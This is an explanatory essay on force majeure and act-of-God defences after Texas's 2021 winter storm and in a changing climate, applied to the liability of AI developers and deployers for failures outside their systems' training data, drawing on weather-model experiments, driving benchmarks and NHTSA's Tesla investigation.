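Pioneer had agreed to deliver 20,000 MMBtu (million British thermal units) of gas a day to MIECO, an energy trading firm, at Ehrenberg on the Arizona-California border. Its gas came mainly from its own wells in the Permian Basin of west Texas. The wells froze, and Pioneer delivered nothing from 16 to 19 February. MIECO bought replacement gas for about $9 million more than the contract price and sued for the difference. It argued that Pioneer could have bought plenty of gas at Ehrenberg, which was about 900 miles from the frozen region.

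The Fifth Circuit held that a storm can "prevent" delivery without making it impossible, rejecting MIECO's first argument. The clause also required Pioneer to show that it could not have overcome the event by due diligence, which would be pointless if the event already had to be insurmountable. MIECO's reading would also have given the seller less protection than the common-law excuse of impossibility, which applies without any clause. The court also relied on its earlier observation, in a dispute over hurricanes Katrina and Rita, that a seller could never use such a clause if it had to keep buying gas as long as anyone in the world had some to sell.

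MIECO also argued that Pioneer had not lost its "gas supply", because that supply included gas Pioneer could buy. The court held that a producer's supply is the gas it produces. The history of the standard form supported this. In 2005 the drafting committee rejected a proposal to allow force majeure only when the operator of the delivery point declared it, and it rejected a similar proposal after the storm. MIECO had also negotiated stricter terms with two other trading partners, which it would not have needed if the standard form already had that effect.

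A producer's supply can still include more than the gas it earmarked for a contract. In *Virginia Power v. Apache* (2009), also about the two hurricanes, Apache declared force majeure and then sold other gas at higher prices, and Virginia Power ended up buying some of it. Apache argued that it had lost its supply because it had earmarked particular offshore platforms for the contract. The Texas court held that Apache's supply included all of its own gas that was available for the contract, since the contract did not mention particular platforms.

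The Fifth Circuit sent the Pioneer case back on one issue, whether the company had made reasonable efforts. In October 2025 Judge Jane Boyle of the federal district court in Dallas found that it had. Taylor Hall reports on the Energy & the Law blog that the judge relied on Pioneer's preparations before the storm, when it insulated wells and equipment, adjusted its allocations and prepared its field crews. She also accepted that the gas industry does not expect a producer that has lost its supply to buy gas on the spot market. Such purchases would distract it from restarting its wells and push up prices in an emergency.

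The last reason, about the market as a whole, is less convincing as a reason for making MIECO pay. MIECO bought the replacement gas, so demand was presumably much the same as if Pioneer had bought it. The point about restarting wells is stronger, though MIECO said that a purchase took seconds on an electronic exchange. The ruling probably rests mainly on the evidence of industry practice, and an AI developer could not yet point to an equally settled practice.

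A day earlier, a state court, the Texas Business Court, had reached a similar result for another seller in *Marathon Oil Co. v. Mercuria Energy America, LLC* (2025). It held that the seller did not have to buy spot gas or buy back its delivery obligation, either before declaring force majeure or as part of its reasonable efforts.

### A middleman with other suppliers

Targa Gas Marketing resells gas that it buys, much of it from affiliated companies that run processing plants. It produces none itself. In October 2020 it agreed to sell MIECO 15,000 MMBtu a day at a fixed monthly price and another 30,000 a day at a daily market price, for delivery in north-eastern Kansas. Over six days in February 2021 it should have delivered 270,000 MMBtu. It delivered less than 5% of that, with 9,375 on the first day, 3,164 on the fifth and nothing on the other four.

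Output at the plants that Targa relied on had fallen by 80%. Its contract had an extra term that treated a force majeure claim by an affiliated supplier as force majeure for Targa, and the district court excused Targa. Yet Targa admitted that over seven years it had bought an average of 29% of its gas from unaffiliated companies, and an employee said it bought from 25 to 50 sellers a day.

In December 2025 a Fifth Circuit panel reversed the ruling. Judge Southwick (2025), in *MIECO L.L.C. v. Targa Gas Marketing L.L.C*, rejected both sides' definitions of the gas supply. Targa had counted only the sources it chose to use during the storm, and MIECO had counted any gas reasonably available at the delivery point. He defined the supply as the sources Targa had normally used under the contract since October, leaving out the days just before the storm, when the market was already reacting. Targa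 did not have to look beyond those sources. But if it normally bought some gas on the spot market, and gas was still on sale there, it had not lost that part of its supply. The higher price was economic hardship, which the form does not excuse.

Targa also argued that it only had to show that it would have delivered without the storm. Southwick replied that it was not enough for the storm to be one cause of the failure, because the contract also required reasonable efforts. He left it to the district court to determine what Targa had tried, what its usual sellers still had to sell, and what would have been reasonable.

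If 29% of the gas for this contract came from outside the group, Targa would have owed about 13,000 MMBtu a day even with no gas from its affiliates, provided that much was available on the market. The true share is uncertain because the 29% figure describes Targa's business as a whole, and the Kansas pipeline accounted for only a small part of its sales.

After the gas industry protested, the Fifth Circuit's *MIECO L.L.C. v. Targa Gas Marketing L.L.C* (2026), an order issued in July, withdrew the force majeure part of the panel's opinion. The judges called the issue close, found too little Texas authority to settle it, and accepted that they might have upset expectations the industry relied on. They asked the Texas Supreme Court, which has final authority on Texas law, two questions. Does the form require a seller who is not a producer to buy on the spot market during a force majeure event,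 if it was already buying part of its supply there? If so, what counts as "reasonable efforts"?

The Supreme Court of Texas agreed to answer and scheduled argument for 2 December 2026 (*Orders Pronounced August 7, 2026*, 2026). A ruling within days of argument would be very unusual, so Texas law on middlemen was almost certainly still unsettled in early December. Southwick's analysis is still useful as reasoning, but nobody can cite it as the law.

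The judges did not withdraw their ruling on a smaller dispute, over how to price the little gas that Targa had delivered. Targa spread it across both contracts and relied on the Texas version of section 2-615, which lets a seller in a shortage divide its goods in any fair and reasonable way. A jury found that Targa had to count the gas first towards the cheaper contract, as was customary in the trade.

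Buyers who received gas could still face very large bills. CPS Energy, San Antonio's city-owned utility, bought gas at storm prices and argued that the contracts were unconscionable, meaning too unfair for a court to enforce. Texas Public Radio's *Judge rules against CPS Energy in $400 million 2021 winter storm gas* (2026) reports that a judge rejected the argument in July and ordered CPS to pay nearly $400 million to two subsidiaries of the pipeline company Energy Transfer. CPS had earlier backed MIECO in the Pioneer appeal, warning that a lenient reading would encourage sellers to declare force majeure and resell the gas at inflated prices.

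### Developers as producers, deployers as middlemen

The distinction between producers and resellers is older than the gas trade's form contract. In *Howell v Coupland* (1876), an English farmer sold 200 tons of potatoes to be grown on his land. Disease ruined most of the crop, and the court excused him because the parties had contracted for potatoes from that land. A merchant who had promised 200 tons of potatoes without naming a source would have had to buy them elsewhere.

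When a storm cuts off an AI developer's service, the developer seems to be in a similar position to the farmer or Pioneer. A hospital that subscribes to a particular diagnostic system has bargained for that system. If a hurricane shuts down the data centre that runs it, the developer has lost its only source, and it would be strange to expect it to supply a competitor's product. Pioneer's insulated wells suggest that a court would then ask whether the developer had prepared, for example with a second data centre outside the storm's path.

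The comparison is much weaker for a system that keeps running and makes a mistake. The storm kept Pioneer from producing gas, but Waymo's software was still working when the car drove into floodwater in San Antonio. A closer parallel would be a producer that delivered contaminated gas because its filters failed in the cold. The buyer would argue that the filters were inadequate before the weather changed and that the seller chose them. In the courier's case, the developer's better argument would be that the lease never promised a car fit for floods, which does not depend on force majeure.

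The deployer resembles Targa in its dealings with its own customers. Suppose the courier firm keeps its robot cars in the depot during a flood and a pharmacy's parcels do not arrive. On Southwick's reasoning, a firm that normally sent 29% of its parcels with human drivers would have to keep using them, even at emergency rates, as long as drivers were available and the roads were passable. A firm that used only robot cars would have lost its whole supply and would owe the pharmacy only reasonable efforts. The firm that kept a backup would therefore have the heavier duty, which is an awkward result. A court could correct it by treating the lack of a backup as a failure to make reasonable efforts, much as Judge Boyle gave Pioneer credit for preparing its wells.

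Substitutes are also harder to find for AI than for gas. One seller's gas is as good as another's, but a hospital cannot replace a diagnostic system overnight. If it still employs enough doctors, it may be able to have them make the diagnoses instead.

A deployer risks the same kind of loss that MIECO suffered in the Pioneer case if its developer has a broad force majeure clause and its own customers have agreed to none. MIECO was also a middleman, with gas to resell, and when the court excused the producer, MIECO had to bear the $9 million cost of the replacement gas. Targa had tried to protect itself against this with the term that let it rely on its affiliates' claims, but in December 2025 the panel still did not excuse it completely.

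## When does a rare event become foreseeable?

Unless a contract settles the matter, a court deciding whether a flood or storm excuses a party has to decide whether somebody should have expected it. The answer changes as people learn more about a hazard, so an excuse that once worked may later fail. Climate science complicates the decision by giving judges reasons to distrust the local records they have mostly relied on.

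### The arithmetic

Engineers use the term "hundred-year flood" for a flood that has a 1% chance of occurring in any given year. Despite the name, a town is not safe for a century after one has passed. If each year is independent of the others, the chance of no such flood in 30 years is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, so the chance of at least one is about 26%. If the yearly chance doubles to 2%, the chance of at least one in 30 years rises to about 45%.

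The same calculation applies across places. Suppose a developer supplies cars to courier firms in 100 cities, each with a 1% yearly chance of a severe flood. If the floods were independent, the chance that at least one city would flood this year would be about 63%. Neighbouring cities share storms, so the true figure would be somewhat lower. Even so, the developer is likely to face a flood somewhere in an ordinary year, while the risk to each courier firm is remote. A court could therefore find the same storm foreseeable for the developer but not for the courier firm.

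### Why the record misleads

Engineers estimate the 1% flood from past measurements. This works only if future floods follow the same pattern as past ones, an assumption that scientists call stationarity. Rossi and Ruhl (2023) explain in *Adapting Private Law for Climate Change Adaptation* that people have planned most of the world's infrastructure on this assumption and that climate change has made it false. Averages, upper and lower extremes, and the relationships between parts of the climate are all changing. For example, engineers had set British railway track to be free of stress at 27°C. In July 2022 the temperature reached a record 40°C, and parts of the network almost stopped.

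A local record is slow to show such a change. Suppose the yearly chance of a severe flood in one town doubled from 1% to 2% thirty years ago. The town would still have had a 55% chance of seeing no such flood since then, compared with 74% if nothing had changed. An engineer could therefore learn very little from thirty years without a severe flood. A court that looked for a warning in those years would find none, although the risk had doubled. The evidence would have to come from climate models or from records that scientists had pooled from many places.

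### The case for narrowing the defences

*Re-examining Acts of God* (Fraley, 2010) argues against the rule that nature must be the sole cause of the loss, which assumes that courts can separate human causes from natural ones. It argues that nobody can do this for the weather now that human activity has altered the climate, and suggests replacing the defence with ordinary causation analysis. American courts faced the same difficulty before global warming became a concern, when they heard about a dozen claims over altered weather after people began seeding clouds to make rain in the 1950s. In 1963 a New York judge suggested replacing the term "act of God" with one that allowed for human causes.

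Fraley's most persuasive example comes from Appalachia, where coal companies remove the tops of mountains, along with the soil and plants that used to absorb rain. Some areas now have "hundred-year" floods every year. The companies call these floods acts of God, and Fraley reports that courts have been unwilling to hold the companies responsible. But a claimant can answer the act of God argument without a new theory of nature, because a company that strips a mountain has changed the drainage, much as the Nebraska railway did with its embankments, and the ordinary rule on contributing causes covers both.

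Fraley's broader argument goes too far. If any human influence on the weather defeated the defence, a county with a well-built bridge would lose the defence because of emissions from power stations on other continents. In practice, courts look for a contribution by the defendant, as the North Dakota court did in *Frank*. Fraley accepts that a particular defendant may not be at fault.

Dellinger (2016) argues in *An "Act of God"?* that courts should not excuse parties for impracticability when severe weather was highly foreseeable, since its causes and effects are now well known. Where the contract does not cover the risk in enough detail, she would have courts share the loss more equitably. This last proposal may be the most useful, because the excuse usually puts the whole loss on one side.

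In an earlier article for a Peruvian law journal, *Rethinking «Fuerza Mayor» in a World of Anthropogenic Climate Change*, Dellinger lists flood and rainfall records broken in Peru. The Amazon flooded Iquitos at its highest recorded level in April 2012, the Rímac had its largest recorded flood that December, and Arequipa had its most intense and prolonged rainfall on record two months later. The list is weaker evidence than it looks, because a large country will often break a record somewhere. Dellinger also concedes that nobody can blame climate change on a single company, and that never allowing the force majeure excuse may sometimes be too harsh.

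Rossi and Ruhl make the proposal that a court could adopt most easily. They want judges to presume the "foreseeability of nonstationarity", meaning that everyone should expect extremes to exceed past limits. A defendant could then no longer succeed merely by showing that nothing similar had happened nearby. The Alabama Supreme Court, like the Missouri court in *Kennedy*, has defined an act of God by local history. Rossi and Ruhl would have courts look instead at all the predictive evidence available to the defendant's industry, including tools that estimate climate impacts for areas as small as a square mile. If the defence survived at all, it would cover only weather that nobody could have anticipated with current science. Where a force majeure clause was ambiguous, courts would ask which party was better able to control the risk.

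In 1973 a Missouri appeal court heard a claim against an electricity company that had cut off customers during what the company called a record heat wave. The judges held that the company had a duty to plan for foreseeable changes in demand.

Italian law has a comparable defence, *caso fortuito*, or fortuitous event. ANCE's *Danni causati da pioggia intensa quando sussiste la forza maggiore* (2016) quotes a 1991 ruling that even an event that recurs only occasionally is foreseeable. In 2019 Italy's Court of Cassation held that judges cannot rely on common experience to decide that rain was unforeseeable and exceptional, according to Foroeuropeo's *Responsabilita' civile*. Lolli (2025), writing about the Emilia-Romagna floods in *Le cronache dell'alluvione e gli interventi nel mondo del diritto*, argues that disasters linked to climate change can no longer count as fortuitous. Maranca (2025),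 in *Cassette di sicurezza e eventi alluvionali*, suggests that banks may also lose this defence when safe-deposit boxes flood. Courts have excused a bank if its premises could withstand ordinary events, and more frequent flooding may widen what counts as ordinary.

Stea (2026), in *La responsabilità penale dei pubblici amministratori per eventi fortuiti naturali*, discusses the Rigopiano hotel, which an avalanche destroyed in 2017, and proposes judging foreseeability by class of event. Presumably it would then be enough that officials could foresee avalanches, even if they could not foresee that particular one.

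### The replies

Someone who knows that storms are getting heavier still cannot predict how high a particular creek will rise on a given night. If knowing the general trend were enough, every flood would be foreseeable, and foreseeability would no longer distinguish careful defendants from careless ones. Rossi and Ruhl accept part of this objection. They say that treating climate change as foreseeable does not make every climate-related harm foreseeable, and they would not expect a company to anticipate more than experts can. A railway should stop laying new track for 27°C, but it need not have predicted every chain of failures that a heat wave could set off.

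Cost is another limit. Suppose a flood would do $1 million of damage to a depot. At a 1% yearly chance, the expected loss is $10,000 a year, so a flood barrier costing $15,000 a year isn't worthwhile. At 2%, the expected loss is $20,000 and the barrier becomes worthwhile. Climate evidence can therefore change what reasonable care requires without requiring protection against everything. Rossi and Ruhl think this kind of cost balancing probably wouldn't require builders to design for the worst case, though it could require them to expect worsening conditions and take cost-effective precautions. They would consider requiring more where a failure would harm people who cannot protect themselves or buy insurance.

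Some scholars want courts to keep excusing parties hit by extreme weather. Alexander, in *Excusing Performance of Contractual Obligations*, considers it efficient and equitable to suspend or modify obligations after a climate-related disaster. Schwartz (2020), in *Contracts and COVID-19*, accepts hurricanes as excuses even if human-caused climate change is partly responsible for them.

Alexander also notes that American courts have sometimes read foreseeability broadly, treating the closing of the Suez Canal, the US entry into the Second World War and the energy crisis of the 1970s as foreseeable. The contracts scholar Joseph Perillo criticised this approach. He would ask whether an event was so unlikely that reasonable parties would see no need to say who bore the risk. This is a better test than asking whether anyone could have imagined the event, and it leaves room for climate evidence,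 since parties should bargain over a hazard that has become more likely. By 2026 a supplier of robot cars in San Antonio could hardly have thought floods too unlikely to address in a contract.

Parties can avoid much of the argument over foreseeability by careful drafting. Thomas and James, two lawyers at Eversheds Sutherland, suggest that a contract in a hurricane-prone region should state how intense a hurricane must be, and how long it must last, to excuse performance. Grenada's government bonds have a clause that postpones repayments after a defined disaster, so when Hurricane Beryl triggered it in 2024, nobody had to argue about whether the hurricane was foreseeable.

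### Court decisions since 2024

Few recent decisions have depended on climate evidence, and the most relevant did not directly concern act of God or force majeure. When Rossi and Ruhl wrote their article, a database of more than 1,400 American climate cases contained no private common-law claim for failing to adapt. Alexander found no leading Swiss ruling on whether a climate-related disaster excuses a party from performing a contract. The Texas gas cases after Winter Storm Uri depended on contract wording and what the sellers had done.

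Hurricane Harvey led to important American rulings on flooding. In 2017 it dropped more than 50 inches of rain on the Houston region, where the Army Corps of Engineers runs two dams, Addicks and Barker, to protect the city centre. Upstream homeowners said that the Corps had planned to use all the available storage even if this flooded private land. They claimed compensation under the constitutional rule that the government must pay for property it takes, whether or not it was negligent. In *Ablan v. US* (2025), the Federal Circuit upheld the government's liability. According to The Texas Tribune (2025), the judges found that the government "was aware or should have been aware" that the dams could not protect nearby communities. This knowledge was about the dams' limits and does not seem to have required climate projections.

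Downstream owners, whose land flooded when the Corps released water, lost at first. In 2020 a judge of the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the US government, remarked that the last storm of this size would have occurred during the life of Jesus. He ruled that the owners had no right to perfect flood control "in the face of an Act of God", as Fed Circuit Blog reports. The same court has since ruled that the government may be liable downstream as well, according to *Court of Federal Claims Finds Takings Liability for Downstream Flooding* by Marzulla, a law firm that has taken part in the litigation. Harvey looks unforeseeable if a court asks about the rainfall, but much less so if it asks what the Corps would do with the water once its reservoirs filled.

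A German case shows how much can depend on the choice of expert. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, sued the energy company RWE over the risk that a glacial lake would flood his house. Baker McKenzie's *Germany milestone decision gives a tailwind to climate lawsuits against companies* (2025) reports that the court's experts put the chance of a flood wave reaching the house at 1% over 30 years. His expert said that thawing permafrost was weakening the rock and put the chance at 10% or even 20%. The court's experts' estimate is equivalent to a flood roughly once in 3,000 years, and his expert's to one every 135 to 285 years. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm accepted its experts' view and dismissed the claim because the house was not in immediate danger.

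The court was much more receptive to the general science. According to Paul Hastings' *RWE Case Establishes Legal Precedent for Corporate Climate Accountability Worldwide*, it accepted studies linking a company's emissions to particular risks as evidence and found that harm from emissions had been foreseeable since at least the 1960s. Lliuya therefore won on the broad question but lost on the risk to his own house. Critics of Rossi and Ruhl's position would insist on this distinction between a trend and a particular event.

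Other claims have also had mixed results. The Australian Federal Court rejected a negligence claim against the national government in 2025, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. In the United States, the Conservation Law Foundation has sued ExxonMobil under environmental statutes for failing to prepare coastal facilities for rising seas and floods. The Environmental Law Institute notes that the foundation relies on international climate reports, government flood maps and studies of particular sites. Negligence claimants would probably use the same kinds of evidence to show what a company should have known.

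### When the designer knows the record is unreliable

An engineer who knows that the climate has changed cannot fairly claim that a storm was unforeseeable because nothing in the old measurements pointed to it. Knowing that a record is unreliable is a limited form of foresight. It does not identify the next storm, and it would be unfair to make a designer pay for every surprise on that basis alone. But it gives the designer reason to leave a safety margin, watch for changes in conditions, revise the estimates, and tell customers which conditions the data covered.

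The same reasoning applies to a developer that trains an AI system on past data and knows that conditions in use will differ. The developer may know only that something will change, while a railway engineer can learn from climate scientists that heat waves will get hotter. But the developer can usually act much sooner. A railway needs years to replace its track, while Waymo narrowed its cars' operating limits on the day of the San Antonio accident. A developer that receives reports from every city where its system runs, and can send out an update within days, should not be able to excuse itself for long by saying that its training data contained nothing similar.

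## What can a developer know in advance about failures outside its training data?

A developer usually knows how often its AI system made mistakes in testing. It knows less about conditions the tests left out, but it can learn a good deal about them before anybody is hurt. Several experiments published since 2025 help measure how much it can learn.

### Where measured accuracy runs out

Suppose a developer builds software that decides from a camera picture of a road whether a car can get through. It collects 100,000 pictures from a few cities, and people label each one. A training program then adjusts the software until its answers match most of the labels. The developer tests the software on another 10,000 pictures it had kept aside. If 200 answers are wrong, the estimated error rate is 2%, with the usual statistical margin of about 0.3 percentage points either way.

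This margin holds only for pictures that come from the same mix of places, weather and light. When the software is used in a wetter city, the mix changes. Engineers call this "distribution shift", because the new inputs come from a different statistical distribution. After a shift, the error rate might still be 2% or it might be 60%, and the developer can't tell which from the original test.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, distinguish data shifts that change how a familiar thing looks from those that introduce a new kind of thing. Fog blurs a road, but the right answer about it may stay the same. Software trained on pictures without sinkholes may have no suitable answer for one. Li and colleagues call shifts "the norm rather than the exception". Their examples include hospitals with different scanners, lane markings that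 vary between cities, and speakers with different accents.

Even when a test includes a rare condition, a developer who looks only at the average error rate can miss failures in that condition. Suppose 1% of the test pictures show flooded roads, and the software gets half of those and 2% of the rest wrong. Its overall error rate is only about 2.5%. The developer has to measure the error rate on the flooded pictures separately to see the problem.

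### General knowledge, categories and particular events

Any developer can know that an AI system will eventually meet conditions that differ from its training data, but that doesn't tell an engineer what to test. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) make a slightly more specific claim about language models in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*. In their deliberately simplified mathematical model, a chatbot can start inventing court cases when a lawyer asks about a point on which it has little training data, so they call such inventions a foreseeable engineering risk.

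A developer can identify the kinds of conditions that might cause failures long before it knows how often they will. The developer of a car that drives by camera can easily list fog, smoke, heavy rain, standing water, low sun and ice on the lens, and can then test each one. If the car makes 300 independent runs through fog without a failure, the developer can be about 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1% of such runs. To show with the same confidence that it fails in fewer than one in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 runs without a failure.

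People usually can't know that a particular event will happen until shortly before it does. No engineer could have known in January 2026 that a certain road in San Antonio would be under water on the night of 20 April. By that evening, with two flash flood warnings in effect, anyone following the weather could have known that some of the city's roads were likely to flood. Whether a court calls a failure foreseeable may depend on whether it asks about flooding on that particular road or on the city's roads in general.

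### Removing the worst storms from the data

Weather forecasting offers the clearest evidence, because researchers can remove a hazard from a model's training data and then test how the model performs when that hazard occurs. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) does this with FourCastNet, an AI model that learns from past weather to predict the atmosphere six hours ahead and repeats the step to forecast further ahead. Its normal training data covers the globe from 1979 to 2015.

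The team removed from the training data every moment when sea-level air pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This cut a quarter of the data, including roughly every tropical cyclone of Category 3 or above on the five-step scale of strength. For comparison, they cut the same amount at random from another version of the data but kept all the strong storms. They trained five copies of the model on each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

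The copies of the model trained on strong storms forecast the new ones fairly well but slightly underestimated their strength. The copies trained without them never reached the true strength of any of the 20 new storms. Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 mph in a day in 2023, yet every forecast from these copies showed the storm weakening at first and then slowly recovering to about Category 3. When the team started the model from a storm stronger than any in its training data, it forecast that the storm would weaken towards the strengths in that data, and nothing in the output suggested that the forecast was wrong.

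Standard accuracy scores would not have revealed the problem either, because all these versions did about equally well on global weather and on weak cyclones. But a developer can find the limit of the model's training without running a forecast, by looking up the strongest storm in the training data. The developer can also repeat the deletion experiment. Each copy of FourCastNet took about a week to train on four graphics processors, though newer weather models cost much more to train.

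Deleting strong storms from only one ocean did less harm. Copies trained without strong western Pacific cyclones, but with strong cyclones from elsewhere, forecast strengthening for every Category 5 storm tested in the western Pacific. For three of the 13 storms, they did about as well as copies trained on the full data. Strong storms from outside the tropics, which can have equally low pressure, did not help, because different physical processes drive them. A developer would therefore have a weak argument that a hazard was new to one city if its system's training data included the same hazard in others. Sun and colleagues put the "burden of proof" on anyone who claims that a model can handle extremes beyond its training data.

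### Newer weather models

FourCastNet is an early model, and its successors are better at extremes. In 2026 Zhang and colleagues reported that AI models still forecast record-breaking heat worse than physics-based ones. In October, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues replied in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) that this comparison was unfair. Many AI models produce something like an average of the possible outcomes, which rarely reaches an extreme, while a single run of a physics model can reach one by luck.

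Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles, which are sets of forecasts meant to cover the range of likely outcomes. They counted a temperature in 2022 as a record if it was higher than every value from 1979 to 2017 for that place, month and hour. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble of the European weather centre ECMWF. For two AI systems, the share was 9% to 21%. A simple statistical correction lowered the physics ensemble's share to between 9% and 16%, but the AI systems still did better on other measures.

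This does not contradict the cyclone experiment, in which Sun and colleagues deleted strong storms everywhere from the training data. A record for one town in one month is often ordinary weather in another place or season, so an AI model's training data may include plenty of similar weather. The heat study also covers only one year.

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes researchers at the insurer AXA, tested newer models on 178 cyclones. Google DeepMind's FGN, one of the systems in the heat study, predicted the positions of 2025 storms better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms that could be compared. But FGN and an older Google model underestimated peak winds, while the ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. A developer that sold such a system to a port in 2027 would know from published research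 that it predicted storms' positions well but underestimated their peak winds, and could warn the port.

Developers can test a system on an unprecedented storm before one occurs. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) searched for small changes to the starting weather that would turn Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, towards the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy turned in 2012. They found a storm with a Sandy-like track and a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's, and produced similar storms from four other hurricanes. An invented storm is only as realistic as the weather model behind it, so a poor result on one would justify further investigation but would not prove a defect.

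### Driving in bad weather

Developers of driving software can also simulate bad weather. *nuScenes-C*, a public test set, adds computer-generated snow, rain and fog to recorded drives. *GraphWorld* (2026) reports that the average collision rate of a planner, the part of a driving system that chooses the car's path, roughly doubled from 0.08 on clean recordings to 0.16 to 0.17 in the three kinds of weather. An earlier planner, SparseDrive, scored 0.30 to 0.36 in the same weather. These figures let a developer compare designs and see which weather raises collision rates most before selling a system, but they do not predict crashes on the road because the planners' choices could not change what happened next in the recorded scenes.

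*ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested general AI models and models built for driving on more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions, made from camera, laser and radar recordings of real rain, sleet, snow and fog. Most of the models chose the cautious action more than 90% of the time when visibility was poor, but they were much worse at judging where the danger was. OpenAI's GPT-5 chose caution in 92% of cases, but it scored only 54% at telling whether a proposed path was safe and 44% at telling how well a given sensor could detect an object. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 72% and 54% on those two tasks.

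These models are not the software in a robotaxi, and newer versions have replaced both. A high score for caution is also easy to get, because a model that always slowed down would probably earn one. Yan and colleagues attribute the weak sensor judgments largely to weather, but GPT-5 scored about 40% on them in normal conditions and 54% in sleet, so weather cannot be the whole explanation. The more useful result for a developer is that the team narrowed the gap after measuring it. Training on similar questions raised a small model's score from 52% to 99% at judging paths and from 41% to 66% at judging what a sensor could see.

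### The Tesla investigation

NHTSA is investigating whether cars already on the road have a similar weakness. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers and brakes but relies on a driver to step in. In mid-2021 Tesla began to remove radar and rely on cameras alone, and it added software meant to detect when the cameras cannot see well. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes in conditions such as glare and airborne dust, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect that its view was impaired or alerted the driver only immediately before impact.

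Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to the regulator on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to its detection software the next day. By Tesla's analysis, that update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. Tesla also told the investigators that gaps in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, and they think crashes may have gone unreported as a result. A developer with millions of cars on the road encounters more rare conditions than anyone else, but it can learn from them only if it can find them in its records.

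NHTSA upgraded its investigation of Tesla in March 2026, a step that could lead to a recall (TTNews). The investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). In a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA described glare, fog and airborne dust as "relatively common" conditions (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). It also asked for all material connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of using cameras alone. NHTSA extended Tesla's deadline for eight of its answers, including that one, to 23 September (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026).

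A document's title is weak evidence, and by August the regulator had not decided whether the cars were defective. But in its July letter the regulator also asked Tesla to describe any poor-visibility conditions its system cannot recognise. A developer ought to be able to do so before release, at least for conditions as common as fog.

### Alarms for unfamiliar conditions

Many developers add a detector meant to notice inputs unlike the training data. It scores how unusual each input is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more unusual inputs but also flags more ordinary ones.

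When strange inputs are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false. Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 trips a day, ten of them in conditions unlike the training data. A detector that catches 90% of those ten and wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary trips will raise about 109 alarms a day, only nine of them real. If the developer raises the threshold until only 0.1% of ordinary trips trigger an alarm, false alarms fall to about ten a day, but the detector might then catch only five of the ten strange trips. A developer that sets the threshold has some idea of how many cases it will miss, so it would be odd for it to call every missed case a surprise.

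Li and colleagues argue that the common detectors have a deeper fault. Most of them reuse the system they guard and check whether it is unsure of its answer, or whether its internal representation of the input is far from those it formed in training. Neither check directly tests whether the input is new. A program that has learned only to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane as one of them. In one experiment, an image classifier was trained on airplanes, cats and trucks and then shown dogs. A widely used detector scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training had not required the classifier to learn how cats differ from dogs, so the detector treated the dogs like cats. Larger models and more training data did not solve the problem.

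Some failures to detect unfamiliar inputs are provably unavoidable. *GradPCA* (2025) contains a "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that for any detector there is some kind of unfamiliar input on which it does no better than guessing. One can always choose unfamiliar inputs that the detector flags no more often than it mistakenly flags ordinary ones, so an alarm gives no useful information. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) adds that perfect detection is impossible when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, but that a detector can learn the task under some conditions, for instance when the two kinds are far enough apart.

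A developer's lawyer could correctly cite these proofs to show that no detector would have caught everything, but few victims would need to claim otherwise. The theorem holds only because it does not specify the unfamiliar condition. Once engineers have named a hazard, such as smoke or standing water, they can collect examples and train a detector for it. Li and colleagues' results support this approach. Detection improved by more than ten percentage points on average when they used only the features that best revealed a particular kind of unfamiliar input, though those features worked less well for other kinds. The proofs therefore help a developer defend against claims over hazards that nobody had thought of, but help very little with known hazards such as fog.

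### After the alarm

An alarm prevents harm only if the system or a person responds effectively in time, which Waymo's car in San Antonio failed to do. Developers write instructions in advance for how to respond to an alarm, so they can examine those instructions without knowing where or when the next flood will happen.

Time is often the difficulty. A car at 60 mph covers 88 feet every second. If its cameras can see 200 feet through dust, it covers that distance in a little over two seconds, and a driver who gets a warning halfway through has about one second left. The regulator's July letter asked Tesla to measure separately the time from when the obstruction first comes into view until the system recognises it, from recognition to the alert, and from the alert until the system disengages.

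The right response to an alarm depends on where the system is operating. A delivery robot can usually stop, while a car that stops on a fast road may cause a crash. A developer can design diagnostic software to refuse to read an unusual scan and send it to a doctor, but this works only if the hospital keeps a doctor on duty who can read it.

### One site and a hundred

A developer with 100 independent sites has a 63% chance of a once-in-a-hundred-years flood at one or more of them within a year, and about a 95% chance within three years. With ten sites the yearly chance is under 10%, so a small developer can more plausibly call such a flood remote.

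Shared storms can lower these chances sharply. Suppose the 100 sites lie in 20 weather regions and a storm always hits all five sites in a region together. The chance that the developer sees at least one flood in a year falls to about 18%. The average is still one flooded site a year, because each flood now hits five sites. Years with floods are therefore less common but bring larger losses, which matters a great deal to the developer's insurer.

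If a site faces 20 unrelated hazards, each with a 1% chance of occurring in a given year, the chance that at least one occurs that year is about 18%. A deployer who correctly judges each hazard to be remote can therefore still be wrong to assume that none will occur.

A developer can use an accident at one site to protect the others only if the deployer reports it and the contract lets the developer use the data. A hospital that plans to replace its scanner may not think to tell the company that supplies its diagnostic software. The company may then know that a new scanner is a common cause of errors without knowing that the hospital is about to install one.

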